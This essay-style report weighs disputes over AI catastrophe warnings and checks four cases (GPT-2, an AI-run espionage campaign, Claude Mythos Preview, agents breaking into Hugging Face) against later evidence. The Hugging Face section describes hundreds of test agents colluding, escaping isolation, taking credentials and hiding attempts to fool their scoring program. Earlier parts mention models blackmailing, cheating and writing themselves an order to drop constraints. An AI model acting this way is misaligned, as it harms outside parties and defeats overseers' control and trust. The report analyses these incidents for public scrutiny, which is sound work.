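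In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They ask that a theory about how training shapes AI predict something about existing systems, rather than asking for proof that a hostile superintelligence exists, which would be unreasonable.

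Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training will produce AI with alien preferences, much as evolution produced humans who like ice cream. Their evidence includes models that blackmailed someone in a test, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are recognisably human, and that AI mostly behaves well in millions of conversations a day. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour proves little, because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

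They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce errors, acts on every parameter directly, so it should give trainers much closer control over the result. Finally, they dispute that humanity will get only one try. They argue that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it can resist control in some situations but cannot conquer the world. Engineers can correct faults during that stage.

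Readers who replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made two good points. One was that some dangerous behaviour, such as successfully deceiving trainers over a long period, may appear only in very capable systems, so both sides would expect not to see it today. The other was that humanlike preferences can be dangerous too. A human who became superintelligent might be a disaster for everyone else, and training data written by humans contains plenty of greed and cruelty.

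The break-in at Hugging Face, eight months after the essay, shows how hard it is to settle this dispute with evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect agents to ignore the limits of a test, as they did here. But Barnett and colleagues can say that this was a fault in the middle stage, that people noticed it, and that OpenAI can now correct it. Their belief that companies will keep AI under control by testing and patching is therefore no easier to refute in advance than the belief that companies will fail. Khlaaf's standard is a good one, but it applies to assurances as much as to warnings.

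Even setting aside doubts about where such numbers come from, a warning that puts a number on the risk is still hard to test. Suppose someone thinks the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10%, close to Hubinger's figure, or zero. If humanity survives the decade, the chance that the 10% figure was right falls only from 50% to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). A disaster would confirm the warning, but too late to be useful.

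Some warnings are far more testable than others. According to Gulf News, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, concluded in a 2025 report that safeguards in command systems at present prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. They added that this could change if governments put AI into the chain of decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access. Inspectors could check both conditions, so officials can act on the warning and critics know what would disprove it. Neither is true of the prediction that a superintelligence will find some way to kill everyone. That is a good reason not to base detailed regulations on the prediction, but it doesn't make the prediction false.

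### Warnings as a distraction

The linguist Emily Bender objects that the warnings leave out harms caused by AI companies' conduct. *"AI safety" is AI hype* (Bender, 2024) discusses a report commissioned by the U.S. government that called for limits on the computing power used in training and suggested that publishing a powerful model's weights might be punishable by jail. The report located the danger in the model, whereas Bender locates it in what companies do, such as taking creative work without permission, exploiting the workers who clean up a model's output, and selling systems that reproduce discrimination. She writes that all of this would be "business as usual" under the report's proposals.

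This argument is about what governments regulate, so it does not depend on the public forgetting about bias. Jack Stilgoe of University College London warns in Prospect that rules written for "a future fantasy" would mean giving up on governing the technology that exists. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction is more comfortable for the industry than talk of data centres, surveillance or war. She noted that military AI systems are already killing people.

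Vinsel has made a related complaint about academics, which applies to more than extinction risk. *Start Where the Pain Is*, published by Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises his view that researchers who condemn the harms of technology often choose to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, and neglect the things that are hurting people now.

The experiments on headlines found that reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about immediate harms, but they could not show what happens in a legislature. There is a little evidence from California, where lawmakers dealt with a present harm and a possible catastrophe in the same session. Of the four bills that OpenAI supported in September, one would require child-safety audits of companion chatbots and another would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check for dangerous sequences. Nobody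 knows what lawmakers would have passed if they had heard less about extinction.

Many measures, such as independent auditors, incident reports and whistleblower protection, would help expose both a biased hiring system and an AI that evades its overseers. The two concerns conflict more over open models, where a ban on publishing weights might reduce the risk of catastrophe but would also concentrate power in the companies Bender criticises.

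Kokotajlo also accuses the companies of distraction, although he fears extinction himself. He told the Associated Press that their talk of slowing down was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that the warnings had created. So people on both sides of the extinction debate suspect the companies of talking about danger to avoid being forced to act on it.

A government cannot use the distraction argument to decide how to divide its attention without some estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. A year of hearings on extinction is probably a waste if the risk is one in a million, but it is not much time if the risk is 10%. Bender and Stilgoe call the danger imaginary or a fantasy, and their case depends heavily on that description being correct.

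### AI as mere software

Seymour writes that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no more goals than a thermostat, and that any purpose it seems to have belongs to the people who built it. Philip Ball argues in Prospect that AGI is a meaningless category and that AI's real successes come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. Early in 2026 Marcus was still calling the technology "manifestly unreliable".

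These remarks mix doubts about what AI can do with doubts about whether it is dangerous, though many people hold only one of the two. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances, but doubt that it will kill everyone. Khlaaf, by contrast, sees danger in AI's weaknesses. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports her warning that today's models are so unsafe that using them to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures.

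Doubts about AI capability have become hard to defend. By July 2026 someone using Fable, a general-purpose Anthropic model, had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published the proof in a computer-checkable form. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

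Mathematics is an especially good test of the claim that it is all hype, because nobody has to trust the company. Anyone with the training can check a counterexample, and a proof-checking program gives the same result whether or not the company is about to sell shares. Ball's point about narrow systems also looks dated when a model that people use for email and programming can refute a conjecture that specialists had failed to resolve for decades.

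Jones writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. According to Diario TI, OpenAI agrees that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening, but says that AI already speeds up parts of its research. METR, an independent evaluator, reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

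None of this shows that AI wants anything, and Seymour may be right that it does not. But a system can cause harm without having wants, as when a thermostat wired to a faulty furnace burns down a house. Seymour argues more carefully that an observed pattern of behaviour cannot give rise to new goals such as self-preservation. That is difficult to reconcile with a case that OpenAI disclosed in September. Scripps News reports that an unreleased model generated an instruction to itself to "disregard its normal constraints" on its work. Its makers had not given it that instruction, and a system that generates its own instructions in this way can be dangerous even without an inner life.

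The case for doubting the danger is much stronger. A model can test a mathematical idea in seconds, but anyone planning to spread a pathogen has to run slow experiments, get materials from suppliers and avoid the police. Xing notes that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and that so few people have built any because of existing laws and controls on materials. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive. But Stuxnet also shows that an attacker can get past such a gap with a person's help. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project similarly suggests that a much cleverer AI might trick someone into making a virus.

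Security specialists also disagree about less extreme disasters. Amodei warned in September that within months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage. Some experts told the Associated Press that this was far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. But the AP article *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) also reports that researchers increasingly find it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. Sayash Kapoor, who rejects the extinction estimates, expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years. Someone who agrees with Guerrero-Saade that extinction is science fiction could still accept Kapoor's forecast and want hospitals and power grids to prepare for it.

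## Disputed safety warnings checked against later evidence

Critics often accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf. They say advocates called one model after another dangerous, but companies released the models anyway and no disaster followed. Some critics conclude that the next warning must be wrong too. Others conclude only that advocates exaggerate, and that nobody should believe them without evidence.

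It is more reasonable to respond to past false alarms by demanding evidence for new warnings than by dismissing them. A false alarm about one system is weak evidence about later ones, because companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Unlikely disasters also usually don't happen, even when warnings describe the risk accurately. If four new models each independently have a 10% chance of causing serious harm, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of them does. Sometimes the harm doesn't happen because people acted on the warning. Most computers kept working on 1 January 2000 partly because programmers had spent years fixing the date problem.

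A record of overstated claims matters more. If a company has called an ordinary product a breakthrough, people have a fair reason to ask for proof the next time.

In each of the four disputes below, technical people doubted a claim about AI danger, and more evidence came out later. The disputes are famous, not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often warnings turn out to be false.

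### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the full model.

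The GPT-2 announcement does not mention extinction or loss of control, so it is a poor example of a failed prediction of catastrophe. Some press coverage was less restrained, and the digital-rights group EFF complained about headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

Academics who worked on language mostly said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to create hype, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* quotes the researcher Zachary Lipton, who found it remarkable "how *unremarkable* the technology is". Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, argued that withholding the model would hurt students and poorly funded researchers but do little to stop malicious people from copying it, according to VentureBeat's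 *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*.

Anandkumar was right that others could copy GPT-2. Howard estimated that training an equivalent would cost about $100,000 at most, including trial and error. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling then trained one with about $50,000 worth of computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the copy in *OpenGPT-2* before OpenAI released the original, partly because they thought such models were also the best tools for countering machine-written text.

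OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay is unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of evidence, since anyone could already download the students' copy, though that copy had not been out for long. The full model was also only slightly more convincing than a version half its size that OpenAI had already released. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller model's.

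The misuse came later, with better models. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026), which rates news sites, had identified 3,006 websites that pass off AI-written articles as human work, more than twice as many as a year earlier. It linked 358 of them to a pro-Russian influence operation. NewsGuard sells this list to advertisers, so it benefits from finding many sites, but its analysts check each one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that the company banned in August.

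The critics were therefore right about GPT-2 itself, which did little visible harm and which OpenAI could not keep to itself. OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse to expect, and in November 2019 it correctly said they would become more likely as machine-written text became more coherent. Lipton seems to have been right that the method was ordinary, but this was less reassuring than it sounded because companies built today's models largely by using the same method on a much bigger scale.

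### The espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a group of hackers who were using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

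Security researchers objected mainly to what Anthropic left out. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise", traces of the attackers' tools and computers that other organisations can look for to find out whether they are victims too. Anthropic published none. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and doubted the claim about automation, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

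Yann LeCun went further, accusing Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to have open-source models "regulated out of existence", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that he could not reveal everything that pointed to China. There are often good reasons for secrecy in cases of state espionage.

Without logs, it is unclear whether the 80–90% is a share of the steps, the time or the difficult decisions. If people made the few choices on which the campaign depended, AI could have done 90% of the steps and still have been much less important than the figure suggests.

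Other evidence shows that such a campaign was possible, but not that it happened as Anthropic described. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. The Hugging Face break-in eight months later showed that AI agents could keep up an intrusion for days, though these agents used newer models.

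OpenAI's findings suggest that Anthropic's case was unusual. A month before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described other attackers who added AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that its case was the first of its kind.

Fox writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition treats semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups as real incidents. If the report's editors relied on Anthropic's account, the new edition does not independently confirm it. SC Media suggested at the time that statements from victims or government agencies would strengthen Anthropic's claims, but warned that these can take a while. No victim or agency seems to have publicly confirmed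 the claims since.

The critics were right that Anthropic's report on the cyber-espionage campaign lacked the detail that outsiders needed to check its claims and defenders needed to protect their systems. Yann LeCun's stronger charge, that the study was dubious, remains unproven, as does Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in the campaign.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed "a leap" in the model's ability to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. It did not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their own systems first, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing.

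The restriction itself made people suspicious. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by Marcus, quotes someone who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on several cybersecurity tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. Critics also accused the podcaster Rob Wiblin of alarmism over Mythos, and he answered in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

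The AI Security Institute, a British government body, was among the first outsiders to publish test results for Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" when AI was already improving quickly at such tasks. But Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. In the Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the poster cbg0 cited two reasons from the institute's paper, that nobody was defending the simulated networks and that the model lost no points for setting off alarms.

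In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of all the public evidence it could find. The review combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model can exploit flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

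Epoch AI also found out why some sceptics, who had read the test results correctly, had seen no difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the later version that Anthropic gave to its partners. Several of the first tests were also too easy to separate the later version from GPT-5.5, because both scored close to the maximum.

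The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. In curl, a heavily inspected piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and thinks Mythos improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

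Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills, but the public evidence clearly supports only the claim about exploiting flaws. The complaint that outsiders could not evaluate the model was fair in April but much less fair by June.

Whether Anthropic needed to restrict the model is a separate question, and nobody can observe what would have happened in April without the restriction. Epoch AI expects that if the model's abilities were widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence against this expectation, because GPT-5.5 was considerably worse at exploiting flaws than Anthropic's model.

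### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. This time people argued about what the event meant, not whether it had happened. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) describes three reactions. Enthusiasts admired the models. People who worry about existential risk felt vindicated, and Andrea Miotti of the nonprofit ControlAI renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI.

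Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", because OpenAI had loosened the models' usual safeguards for the test. TechCentral.ie saw in it the "absolutely appalling information security" that it considers routine throughout industry, and no sign of a machine mind. OpenAI later disclosed that the models had also reached credentials for accounts on four services. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said of this that "the front door was left open", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

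Experts also disagreed about whether the models had "gone rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says they had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. He thinks "rogue" is the right word if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended rather than malice.

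At first the public had little information besides OpenAI's own statement. The National (2026) reports that the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's explanation poor, and some people suspected a marketing stunt. Three days after the announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

Both sides of the argument could find support in two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's own report makes its security look bad. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July without OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible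 until 20 July.

The other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was written by two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents which OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' instructions had made clear that only one way of solving each task would count. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, which is hard to reconcile with Woodward's description.

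The investigators also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated program would score them, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers. This corrected early accounts of the motive. Many people, including Woodward, had understood the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test, and news reports said that the agents were after the answers.

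Some of the findings are less alarming. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those impossible tasks did much of the early searching for ways to cheat. The agents tried to conceal what they had done, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to deceive the scoring program, not people. The damage Hugging Face has disclosed was limited.

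Poor security explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them for days, but not why hundreds of them tried. The people who blamed OpenAI's security were right about the failure, but wrong if they thought the models themselves gave no cause for concern. Those who felt vindicated were right that AI agents would knowingly exceed their limits. However, they cannot use the case to show that agents would defeat good security, because OpenAI's was poor.

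Klonick, who wrote before the August reports, concedes that the safety community "can plausibly claim vindication". But Klonick worries that fear of an overpowerful machine leads politicians to choose the wrong rules, such as compulsory kill switches, when the incident calls for reporting requirements, independent audits and liability for harm to others. These last three measures seem sensible whichever explanation a government finds more convincing.

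### Why some disputes were easier to settle

The four disputes differ in how much outsiders could see and how precise the original claim was.

| Case | Outside access | Published detail | How specific the claim was | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Selected partners, then everyone | A technical paper at once, the full model after nine months | Four kinds of misuse, no date | Whether the delay helped |
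| Espionage report | None known | A report without indicators of compromise | A percentage with no clear unit | Most of it |
| Mythos Preview | Government testers and partner companies | Test scores and partners' reports | A leap in two named skills | How much better it finds flaws |
| Hugging Face | Three investigators for six days | Reports from both companies and the investigators | General warnings about agents exceeding their limits | How training led to the behaviour |

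Access for outside investigators did the most to settle the factual questions about Hugging Face, but OpenAI set the terms. It chose the period they could examine and could remove anything that was not already public. The investigators mark some removals in the text and say that no others mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI did not pay them. They could not examine its safeguards or its plans for fixing them, and they could not run the model that was mainly responsible.

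Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and the researchers say they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by hand, and the main findings are probably sound, but the finer details of what the agents were thinking deserve more caution.

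A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. METR has asked for similar access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would require running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

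Published detail can partly make up for a lack of access. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training code and data, but its paper was detailed enough for two students to build a close copy. Hugging Face's account of the break-in, published on 29 July, contained code and evidence from its own systems, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's version. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report has no code and omits the exact prompt the agents received. After the espionage report, outsiders had nothing comparable to work with.

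A claim is also easier to judge if it is specific and comes before the evidence. Because Anthropic had named two skills, Epoch AI could assess each separately and reach different conclusions. OpenAI named four misuses in its 2019 warning but gave no date, so the quiet months after GPT-2's release do not refute it. But OpenAI deserves only modest credit for predicting the fake news sites of 2026, since a warning without a deadline has a good chance of coming true eventually if the technology keeps improving.

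A company that restricts a model could do better by saying in advance which tests the model should pass and how far ahead of its rivals it should be. It could then give outside testers enough access to check these claims, and it could set a date for publishing the results, whatever they are. OpenAI did part of this in 2019. When it withheld GPT-2, it promised to discuss the decision publicly within six months, and when it released the model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared.
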